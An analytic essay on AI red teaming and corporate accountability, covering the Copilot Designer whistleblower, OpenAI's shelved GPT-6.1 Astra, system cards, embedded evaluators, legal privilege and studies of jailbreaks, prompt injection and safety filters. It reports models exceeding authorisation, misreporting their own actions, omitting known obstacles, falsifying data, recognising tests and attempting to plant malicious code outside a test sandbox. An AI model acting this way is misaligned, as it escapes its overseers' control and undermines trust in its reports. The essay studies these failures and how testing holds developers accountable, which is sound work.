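Shane Jones was a principal software engineering lead who, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald (2024), worked on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers. In December 2023 he warned the company about violent and sexual pictures from Copilot Designer, its image generator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. He was especially worried that harmless requests could produce them. He wrote that the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced pictures that included a sexually objectified woman.

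O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reports Jones's account of what happened next. Microsoft advised him to take his findings to OpenAI, and he did. He posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and a manager told him that the legal department demanded he delete it, which he reluctantly did. In February 2024 he met US Senate staff, and on 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

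Jones had repeatedly urged Microsoft to take the tool off the market until it had better safeguards. In his letter, quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he wrote that the company "refused that recommendation". He also wanted Microsoft to add disclosures to the product. According to WHDH's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive*, he objected to Microsoft marketing the tool as safe, including for children.

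Microsoft replied that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated Jones's effort to study and test its technology. It said it had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels", but Jones said he had already spent three months trying to get the problems addressed. The reply did not explain why the company had kept the product on sale. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed receiving his letter but would not comment further.

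The account of what happened inside Microsoft comes mostly from Jones. The pictures are better established, because Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* reports that the broadcaster CNBC generated similar ones. This independent reproduction doesn't show how often an ordinary request went wrong, which Microsoft would have needed to know to choose between a withdrawal, a warning and a better filter.

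The dispute over who should fix the problem is more revealing than the pictures. Jones agreed that the "core issue" lay in OpenAI's model, so Microsoft had some reason to refer him to OpenAI. But he told O'Brien that ChatGPT, which also used OpenAI's image generator, had safeguards that already dealt with many of the same problems. Microsoft could therefore have fixed much of its product without waiting for a new model. Companies that build on somebody else's model should name someone responsible for every finding in their own product, even when the cause is elsewhere.

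Jones had reproducible examples, a senior job and a clear recommendation, but he had no right to a reasoned decision from somebody who could withdraw the product. An executive could have rejected his recommendation in writing, saying that the pictures were rare, that a stronger filter would arrive in a month and that the tool would stay available until then. Jones might still have gone to the regulator, but the regulator could then have examined the decision as well as his complaint.

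The case also shows why a process for acting on findings should continue after launch. Copilot Designer was already on the market, so no upcoming release forced anyone to decide what to do. A company can address this by reconsidering a release when someone reports a serious finding, and by setting a deadline for the decision. Otherwise, it may more readily tolerate a fault after launch that would have delayed release if found earlier.

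### GPT-6.1 Astra: a stop from inside

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It was not reliable enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done.

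Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two unnamed safety evaluations. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes continued projects without asking permission and used outside tools when this was unsafe. It had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off: a model that persists is more useful but may also persist in something nobody allowed.

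Of the three cases, this is the strongest evidence that tests can stop a release. OpenAI held the model back before the public could use it because of deception and overstepping, the kind of behaviour it had promised after the GPT-4o episode to treat as grounds for blocking a release. The decision came a day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have been welcome. Free Press Journal calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

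Other circumstances made it easier to stop. Since July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and other incidents had followed, so releasing a model that was worse at staying within bounds would have drawn heavy criticism. The company also had a recent model to sell, GPT-6 Astra, which it had released on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertised that in a new test the model went beyond its authorised target in no cases, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether this was one of the two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on, but it would have been awkward to follow such a claim with a model that overstepped more often.

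The stop was also narrow. On 26 October OpenAI published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for another model in the series, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the earlier Astra had reached a better-known threshold, the Critical level for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI released it with stronger protections. A developer can often put safeguards around a dangerous ability, but this is harder when a model misreports its own actions, because some safeguards rely on those reports.

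OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that this was nearly two months after the company scrapped the earlier update. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work.

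That is close to one of the failings for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The new model may have been much better than the shelved one and only slightly worse than the one already on sale, in which case releasing it could have been consistent with the earlier decision. Or the company may have accepted a risk in November that it had refused in September. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI has not published its standard for release or the shelved model's scores. It is also unclear who decided to shelve GPT-6.1. Jain explained the decision in public but may not have had the power to make it.

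One halted release shows that someone in the company can stop a release, but not that the head of safety could do so against the chief executive's wishes, or would have done so if the company had no other model to sell. A written rule on who can hold a release, and a record of each time someone tried to, would be better evidence than one decision that everyone may have agreed on.

### A decision record for the insurer

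Suppose a call-centre worker persuades the insurer to test questions about family accounts. The testers find the harm described earlier, in which the assistant tells a mother about her adult daughter's psychiatric care. The company's record of the finding might read as follows, with all names and figures invented.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Finding | A tester logged in as a parent and asked why the family's costs had risen. The assistant replied that her 19-year-old daughter had begun to see a psychiatrist. |
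| System | Version 14 of the assistant, with all filters on, 2 March |
| Reproduced | Yes. A second tester got a similar reply in 7 of 20 attempts. |
| Severity | High, rated by Helen Marsh, privacy officer. An ordinary question triggers it, and nobody can undo the disclosure. The product manager proposed "medium", because the mother pays for the plan. |
| Owner | Tomás Rey, head of member data; repair due by 16 March |
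| Decision | Fix. The assistant will no longer be able to read the claims of other adults on a plan. The launch planned for 9 March will wait. |
| Retest | Two testers who took no part in the repair asked 300 questions in English and Spanish. The assistant disclosed no treatment. In four replies it said it could not discuss the daughter's recent claims, which reveals that she has some. |
| Risk accepted | The hint in those four replies, until 30 April, when new wording is due. Accepted by Grace Lindqvist, chief operating officer, because call-centre staff already give the same answer. |
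| Objection | The red team's leader would wait for the new wording. |
| Release | Approved by Grace Lindqvist, 23 March. A complaint about a disclosure, or a change of model, reopens the decision. |

The retest entry gives the number of questions instead of listing the fault as fixed. If the 300 questions were independent, the clean result would be compatible with disclosures in up to about 1 per cent of similar conversations. Lindqvist should know this when she signs, and also that her reason for accepting the hint can be challenged, because the call centre may be giving the wrong answer too.

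The risk Lindqvist accepted falls on the daughter, who had no part in the decision. If the daughter complains in April that her mother learned of her treatment from the assistant, a regulator can ask Lindqvist why she didn't wait five more weeks, and Lindqvist cannot say nobody told her about the problem.

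## Reporting to outsiders who can respond

An executive who signs off on the release of a faulty product is answerable for that decision only if someone outside the company can find out about it. Testers' findings can reach outsiders by several routes, which differ in who the recipients are, what they can check and what they can do in response.

| Route | Who receives the account | What they can check | What they can do |
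|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Anyone | Whether the card agrees with itself, with earlier cards and with the model on sale | Criticise, complain or buy something else |
| Confidential report to a government | An agency | Whatever its legal powers and its staff's skills allow | Fine the company or stop sales if a law says so; otherwise advise |
| Independent evaluation | The developer, then usually the public in part | Whatever the agreement with the developer allows | Publish, or decline to give a verdict |
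| Audit | The company's management or board, sometimes a regulator | Records and procedures, against stated criteria | Refuse a favourable opinion |
| Flaw report from an uninvited researcher | The developer, or everyone if the researcher publishes | One fault, which others can try to reproduce | Press for a repair, at some legal risk |
| Lawsuit | A judge and the opposing side | Documents and witnesses, except what the law keeps confidential | Award damages or order a change |

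A system card is the most public way to report red-teaming results, but it gives outsiders the least power, because its readers cannot make the company answer questions. Regulators and courts can demand answers, though often in private or years after the release.

### What a system card tells outsiders

OpenAI had good reason to explain itself when it released GPT-6 Astra, because the model had a Critical rating for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a search for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Outsiders can learn a good deal from this account, but they learn least about the hired testers.

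| Subject | What an outsider can learn | What an outsider cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | Four private firms with long-standing ties to OpenAI attacked the safeguards. Named organisations, including Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran other tests. | The four firms' names and what OpenAI paid them |
| Effort | One part of the automated testing took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a standard AI chip. Apollo had three days. | How many people the four firms used, how long they worked and how many attacks they tried |
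| Failures | The four firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches found some that produced help with hacking. | How many OpenAI found, how serious they were, and how many of the firms' attacks nearly met the criteria |
| Fixes | OpenAI put protections in place against the new jailbreaks and is still testing them. | Whether any of those jailbreaks still worked afterwards |
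| Remaining risk | OpenAI thinks some jailbreaks that work across many requests probably exist, and that its monitoring may miss misbehaviour. | The full case for calling the safeguards sufficient, which is in an internal report |

The four firms' clean result is hard to judge because OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts. To count, a jailbreak had to obtain help that OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI then checked how much of the model's ability remained after the attack. This is a sensible way to judge severity, because an attack that leaves the model unable to write working code is of little use to a criminal. The firms also had better access than a criminal would, since OpenAI told them which layer of its safeguards had blocked each attempt.

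OpenAI's own testers did find new jailbreaks. They could read the model's written reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which may explain the difference. If OpenAI had published only the firms' result, readers would have overestimated the safeguards.

The UK institute found harmful behaviour that OpenAI's own test had not. OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack tempting targets planted near some very difficult hacking exercises, and it never did. The institute used simulated exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took harmful actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the exercise might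 be a simulation, and the institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo told readers not to be much reassured by low rates of misbehaviour, because Apollo had little time and Astra often showed that it recognised the tests. OpenAI deserves credit for printing this caveat in its own document.

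It also keeps a dated log of changes to the card. Six days after publication, it added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not show that the model is reliable elsewhere. It later corrected some health scores after discovering that it had set up the tests incorrectly. Stelling and colleagues want similar logs for companies' safety frameworks, because without one an outsider cannot easily tell a reasonable update from a weakened promise.

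Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026), which also covers Mythos 5, reports internal and external red teaming of the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help attackers who already had substantial resources. Because Anthropic disclosed that the decision was close, outsiders who disagree at least know which decision to question.

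Comparing companies is harder because they report results that measure different things under different attacks. VentureBeat's *anthropic vs openai red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compared Anthropic's 153-page card for Claude Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's 55-page card for GPT-5. Anthropic reported that, when using tools, its model resisted 96 per cent of attacks that used hostile instructions, or 99.4 per cent with extra safeguards. OpenAI gave two other models a score of 0.86 for obeying the right instructions when instructions conflicted. Readers cannot use these figures to decide which company's models are safer. The length of a card is no better guide, because a long card may only report tests for familiar faults.

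### Misuse, trade secrets and liability

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, argues that red teaming builds trust only when companies disclose what it finds and let outsiders examine the system. Developers have reasons for withholding findings or access, and redacting or delaying a report addresses some of these reasons much better than others.

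The danger of misuse is the easiest to deal with, because a developer can withhold only the working attack and add detail once the flaw is fixed. OpenAI already treats flaws in other companies' products this way. During its tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system. OpenAI told the maintainers but didn't publish the products' names, in case some systems were still unprotected. Jailbreaks may need a longer delay, because an attack that works on one developer's model may also work on another's.

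Trade secrets are more difficult. In *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a person who knew of the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what a company regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a training method might give a company its advantage over competitors and also explain why its model learned to deceive people, so redacting the method would remove the evidence. A regulator could read the full version in confidence and publish its conclusion. Delaying publication also helps, because secrets lose their value as competitors catch up, but by then the developer may have replaced the model.

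Neither redaction nor delay deals with the fear of being sued. An injured user needs evidence that the company knew about a fault on a certain date, and that same evidence damages the company in a lawsuit. Redaction would take it away from her, and a long enough delay may leave her no time to sue. The fear is partly reasonable, because a careful company that writes everything down should not end up worse off than a careless one that writes nothing. But a law can correct this by requiring both companies to keep and hand over the same kinds of records.

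### Researchers whom nobody invited

A researcher who tests a product uninvited does not need the company to approve the scope of the test. *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (Freedom to Tinker, 2024) summarises an October 2024 workshop on such work, held by researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence. At the workshop, Rumman Chowdhury complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind described attacks that had made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that had stolen parts of a commercial model.

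Researchers who test a company's AI safeguards take a risk. The company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get past the safeguards, so it can close their accounts, and they may also worry about laws against computer misuse. In software security, many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who test in good faith and follow certain rules. Many speakers at the workshop wanted the same for AI, including protection from losing access to the model.

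*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes rules for researchers' conduct and a standard form for reporting flaws, so that a company can reproduce a fault and decide how urgent it is. It calls on developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and to protect the people who send them. It also proposes a shared system for passing each report to everyone the flaw may affect. At present, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may have to contact each company separately, and may never hear about the smaller businesses that have built products on those models.

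A shared channel might attract thousands of worthless reports. Its records of unrepaired faults would also be a tempting target for thieves, and the operator could reduce but not remove that risk by forwarding reports quickly and keeping few details. Someone with bad intentions might claim to be doing research, but rules of conduct can deal with much of this problem, for example by withdrawing protection from anyone who copies more private data than is necessary to prove a fault.

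Companies have taken up the bounty most visibly of these ideas. Anthropic has a bounty for ways past its safeguards, and it also lists a live bounty among the tests of prompt injection, in which hostile instructions reach a model through material it reads. OpenAI has a rapid-response programme for newly discovered weaknesses. These arrangements are useful, but each belongs to one company, and a bounty pays only for the faults its sponsor wants to hear about. A researcher who discovers that a chatbot gives worse advice to members of a religious minority may find that her discovery qualifies for no bounty and that she has no promise of protection.

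### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic said these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch a model's training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and releases its models. This would be much better access than three days with a nearly finished model.

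Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Accenture already had a joint business group with Anthropic, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic is also paying for the evaluation. In an open letter, a group of evaluators objected to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. Their objection is reasonable, because Accenture could lose much more than one fee by publishing a harsh report. Anthropic has been discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money.

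Finding such money is not easy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) who would pay for these organisations and how they would support themselves. If developers paid, the evaluators would need a way to stay independent, and public funding would require a government willing to provide it.

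The first open disagreement was over the right to publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

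Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is understandable, because a new evaluator may not know what is sensitive. However, the distinction gives Anthropic the most control over reports by evaluators with the least reputation to protect them. Anthropic could comment on a draft's accuracy without having the power to approve it.

Outside evaluators depend on employees who will talk freely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes this, and the public statements do not settle the matter. Balesni also said that his former colleagues were afraid to talk freely.

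On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers, whether any model has tried to, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It will choose its own priorities within that run.
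- Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot tell the public about results for models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

Apollo obtained fairly strong terms. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence for a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then tell readers how the omission affects its conclusions. It has less freedom to report what employees say. It can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

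Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the agreements fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages and can talk only to certain people. More seriously, none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He reports all three dismissed researchers thought the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI may extend the work, and plans a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027 that would cover how test results affect release decisions. That would come much closer to holding the company to account, because it concerns what managers do with a finding.

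An external auditor of the kind promised in the White House accord could check compliance with the rules. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that outside evaluators still lack uniform rules, face possible conflicts of interest and have much less power than the companies they assess. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to tell from the tests how a model will behave in other settings. An auditor may therefore be able to certify that a company carried out its tests as promised, but should be cautious about certifying that the model is safe.

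American states have begun to take an interest in auditors, notably Illinois with its bill SB 315 and California with a registry. A registry can help to exclude unqualified people. But if developers still choose the auditor from the list, pay them and receive the only full copy of the report, the auditor will have much the same reasons to be lenient as before. A state could change this by appointing the auditor itself or requiring a copy of every report.

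### Findings in court

Suppose a red team reports that a chatbot sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine. The company decides the fault is too rare to justify delaying the launch, and a user later follows such advice and is injured. Her lawyer would normally have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. The report would be strong evidence, because it shows the company knew of the danger before she was hurt.

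TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports that Kip Boyle, a security consultant, made this point at the RSAC 2026 cybersecurity conference, warning that a finding the company chose not to fix could become a "smoking gun". It would be a mistake for a company to avoid testing for this reason. Scott Giordano, a lawyer on the same panel, thought red teaming was rapidly becoming a legal standard, so a court might regard a failure to test as careless too. David Patariu, another lawyer, expected regulators and boards to ask both for the results and for what the company had done about them.

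A written reason for accepting a fault will sometimes help the company. A court might find the company's response reasonable if it recorded that the advice appeared once in 100,000 conversations, added a warning and scheduled a repair. But if the record contains only the finding, the company's lawyers will have little evidence to use in its defence.

Legal privilege may keep such a report out of court. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice, so that people can tell their lawyers the truth. It does not protect the facts in those communications, so the injured user's lawyer could still question an engineer under oath about what the chatbot did. But without the report, the lawyer may not know that the tests took place or which engineer to ask.

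Boyle warned that companies cannot obtain this protection just by copying a lawyer into their emails. Patariu added that trying to claim privilege after a product team has run the tests would look like hiding documents. He advised companies to consult lawyers before testing begins. American courts have also rejected claims under a related rule that protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had directed the work, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.

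Red-team reports usually have an obvious business use, so the same argument could apply to many of them. A company can get legal advice without making its test results privileged if its testers and engineers keep an ordinary record of each fault and repair, and its lawyers write a separate, privileged memo on the company's legal position. Legislators could go further and require companies to send serious findings to a regulator.

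### How supervisors oversee tests of banks

Governments already receive some confidential information about AI models, but they seldom have full powers to act on it. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement and cannot stop a release. California's SB-53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Because the duty covers incidents, it will usually not apply to a fault that testers find and nobody exploits.

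European banks face much stricter rules. Since January 2025 the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required certain banks and other financial firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least once every three years. Specialists first study who is likely to attack the bank and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks, without telling the staff who defend them. The largest banks must use outside testers.

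The supervisor takes part from the beginning. The bank proposes which critical functions to test, but the authorities must validate the scope. Afterwards the bank must give the authority a summary of the findings, a plan to fix the faults, and documents showing that the test followed the rules. The authority then issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test properly. The attestation does not certify that the bank is secure, and a bank can receive one even if the test exposed serious weaknesses.

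The public learns almost nothing from this process, yet it satisfies Bovens's definition of accountability much better than a detailed system card does, because the supervisor knows what the testers found, can ask why a repair is late and has legal powers over the bank. The supervisor can also read the findings without publishing them, which deals with the dangers of misuse and lost trade secrets. The weakness is that customers have to trust the supervisor, who may be overworked or too friendly with the banks.

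AI developers could not adopt the scheme unchanged. A bank's testers have fairly clear aims, such as reaching the payment system, whereas people may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer was harmful. Three years between tests is far too long when companies replace their models every few months. Few public authorities have enough staff who can judge an attack on an advanced model, and letting AI agents attack live systems has already gone wrong.

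Approval of the test's scope would be easier to copy. The EU's AI Office can already demand a developer's records and impose fines, but the developer normally decides what to test. If the office had to approve that choice before testing began, it could add a harm the developer had left out. After the tests, it could also ask for a dated repair plan and publish a short summary once the faults were fixed.

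## What is known about whether red teaming makes systems safer

The claim that red teaming makes AI safer combines three claims: that red teams find flaws, that systems become harder to break when developers repair those flaws, and that people suffer less harm as a result. The evidence that red teams find flaws is very strong. There is fairly good evidence that repairs work against a few of the most dangerous kinds of misuse, which some developers have spent heavily to prevent, but much less evidence that they work against anything else. The studies that support these first two claims did not measure whether people suffered less harm, which is presumably what legislators want when they make red teaming compulsory.

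### Finding flaws

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to try to make a chatbot say offensive or harmful things. After each message, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end of the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The chatbot ran on twelve models, four types in three sizes. The researchers assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which model they were attacking.

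The workers made 38,961 attacks and thought that about 35 per cent of them had succeeded. This figure is rough, because when three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks, their agreement with the attackers about which had worked scored only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some workers also saved time by reusing one insulting template with different words. But even if the reviewers had rejected most of the claimed successes, thousands would have remained.

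A red team can evidently find thousands of flaws and still miss a whole category. In this exercise, Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to obtain harmful computer code, although the models had been trained on some code. Anthropic's own staff also found a type of attack that does not appear in the collection.

Three years later, attackers were still finding flaws easily. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) analyses the Gray Swan contest, in which nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents in 44 simulated settings. They tried to make the agents leak private information, adopt forbidden aims, produce banned material or take banned actions. All 22 models failed repeatedly on every behaviour targeted. Attackers succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions when they addressed the agent directly, and in 27.1 per cent when they planted instructions in material the agent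 read.

The researchers then replayed 4,700 of the attacks on 19 models, and most of the models broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 100 attempts. This high rate is unsurprising, because the attacks were chosen for having already worked. But they also worked on two models that had not been in the contest, which suggests that different developers' models share weaknesses. More capable models were not reliably harder to break.

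These agents used simulated tools, so nobody lost money or data, and the models are now old. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, but a sponsor has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own failures. The contest and the DEF CON exercise leave little doubt that people who attack AI systems will find flaws in them.

How many flaws red teams find depends on what counts as a flaw. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. The researchers then ran eight common automatic judges on the same 1,040 answers from two models. Across both models and all eight judges, the measured success rate ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even an obvious joke, while others count only answers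 that could plausibly hurt somebody.

One of the researchers read all 1,040 answers and considered 48 of them harmful. The eight judges disagreed about 39 of those 48, so they were least reliable on the answers that mattered most. All eight agreed that ten answers were harmful. The choice of judge therefore matters much more for estimating how often a model fails than for showing that it can fail.

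### Making systems harder to break

Ganguli and colleagues also used the attacks to build defences. They trained a program to score how harmless a reply was, based on workers' choices between pairs of replies. One type of model then wrote 16 replies and showed only the two with the best scores. Another type was trained further to write replies that would score well. Because the researchers had assigned workers to models at random, any difference in how often attacks succeeded probably came from the models rather than the attackers.

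The models that chose among 16 replies were the hardest to break at every size, and were also unusually difficult by the workers' own ratings. They were less useful, however, because they often stayed harmless by being evasive. The models with further training seemed to become harder to break as they grew larger, but only on the score they had been trained to raise. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size.

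The experiment also showed why a fix needs testing by people trying to defeat it. Anthropic had previously found that giving a model 14 examples of good conduct made it much less toxic on fixed lists of prompts, but the examples made no discernible difference against live attackers.

Anthropic has since tested successive versions of one safeguard, filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. Engineers write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden subjects, use a language model to produce examples of each, and train the filters on them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to get past an early version. Participants tried to make the model answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could win up to $15,000.

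The researchers estimated from usage logs that the attackers worked for about 4,700 hours, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody found a method that answered all ten questions in even half the detail the model would give without filters. One report seemed to, but only because a software error had let some text through after the filter flagged it, which was useful to discover.

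The early version refused too many harmless requests to be suitable for ordinary use. Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power, though still 23.7 per cent more than a model without filters. It refused an extra 0.38 per cent of customers' requests compared with the unfiltered model. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it refused more than 95 per cent of attacks, compared with 14 per cent without filters. These results are impressive, but people had spent thousands of hours attacking the early version, not this one.

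*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) continued the series after further testing exposed weaknesses in filters that judged answers without seeing the questions. The engineers built a filter that reads each answer alongside its question, and later reduced the computing it needed by having a simpler program pick out suspicious conversations first. For each version, the researchers counted the attacks that obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

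| Version | Attempts | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Computing cost of the filters (older filters = 100) | Share of customers' requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| The same approach in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
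| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rate of serious flaws fell by nearly three-quarters, and the filters became much cheaper to run. But few flaws were found, and if the oldest and newest versions were equally hard to break, chance would produce an improvement at least this large about 15 per cent of the time. The three later versions together had eight serious flaws in 993,000 attempts, and chance would produce an improvement that large over the older filters a little less than 5 per cent of the time. Even that figure overstates the strength of the evidence, because the calculation counts every message as a separate attempt.

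The rounds also differed in the models that the filters guarded, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounties before testing the two-stage version. Attackers in that round found no way to get detailed enough answers to all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A developer that relied on the bounty results alone would have overestimated the system's strength.

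The production version refused one request in 2,000 during a month-long trial on real traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the rate of wrongful refusals was lower. Some users, such as chemistry teachers, might still be refused far more often than average. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the simpler program, when used alone, was more likely than the other filters to flag harmless scientific requests.

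Anthropic designed these filters, ran the tests and reported the results. Outside testers have also seen safeguards improve. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to find, in 10 minutes, a method that reliably got the earlier system to answer forbidden biological questions. With the later system, the expert needed more than seven hours and a new method. The institute does not say whether one developer made both systems, so the gap may partly reflect differences between companies.

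The institute has also broken the safeguards on every system it has tested, and it found that they had improved much less outside biological misuse. Xander Davies, one of its researchers, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that companies have invested in protecting models against a subset of harmful requests, and that his team can get a model to answer others in about 10 minutes. A model can therefore look very robust in its system card and still give toxic answers that people post soon after release.

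Safeguards also vary greatly between developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports the results of running the same automated attacks on four developers' models. It estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the dangerous requests in a subject. The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost of finding one above $14,000. It cautions that these results do not show that any of the models is secure, because it did not try every attack and a skilled attacker would do better.

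FAR.AI had previously red teamed versions of Anthropic's filters, so Anthropic may already have repaired the kinds of weakness FAR.AI looks for. If so, the comparison is slightly unfair to Google and xAI, but the repairs are also an example of red teaming making a system safer.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to red teaming. The UK institute credits new kinds of safety training, extra monitoring, and companies' efforts to find and repair weaknesses quickly. A fair test would compare two teams with the same budget, only one of which had red-team findings to work from. Ganguli and colleagues came closest to this in 2022, but the models they used are now very old.

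### Reducing harm to people

The crowdworker experiment, the agent contest and the tests of Anthropic's filters all ended when the attackers stopped, and the researchers did not go on to count how many people the released products harmed. Srivastava and colleagues write that research shows red teaming significantly improves an organisation's ability to anticipate and reduce risks, but the standard metric they describe is the attack success rate, which does not measure what happens to users.

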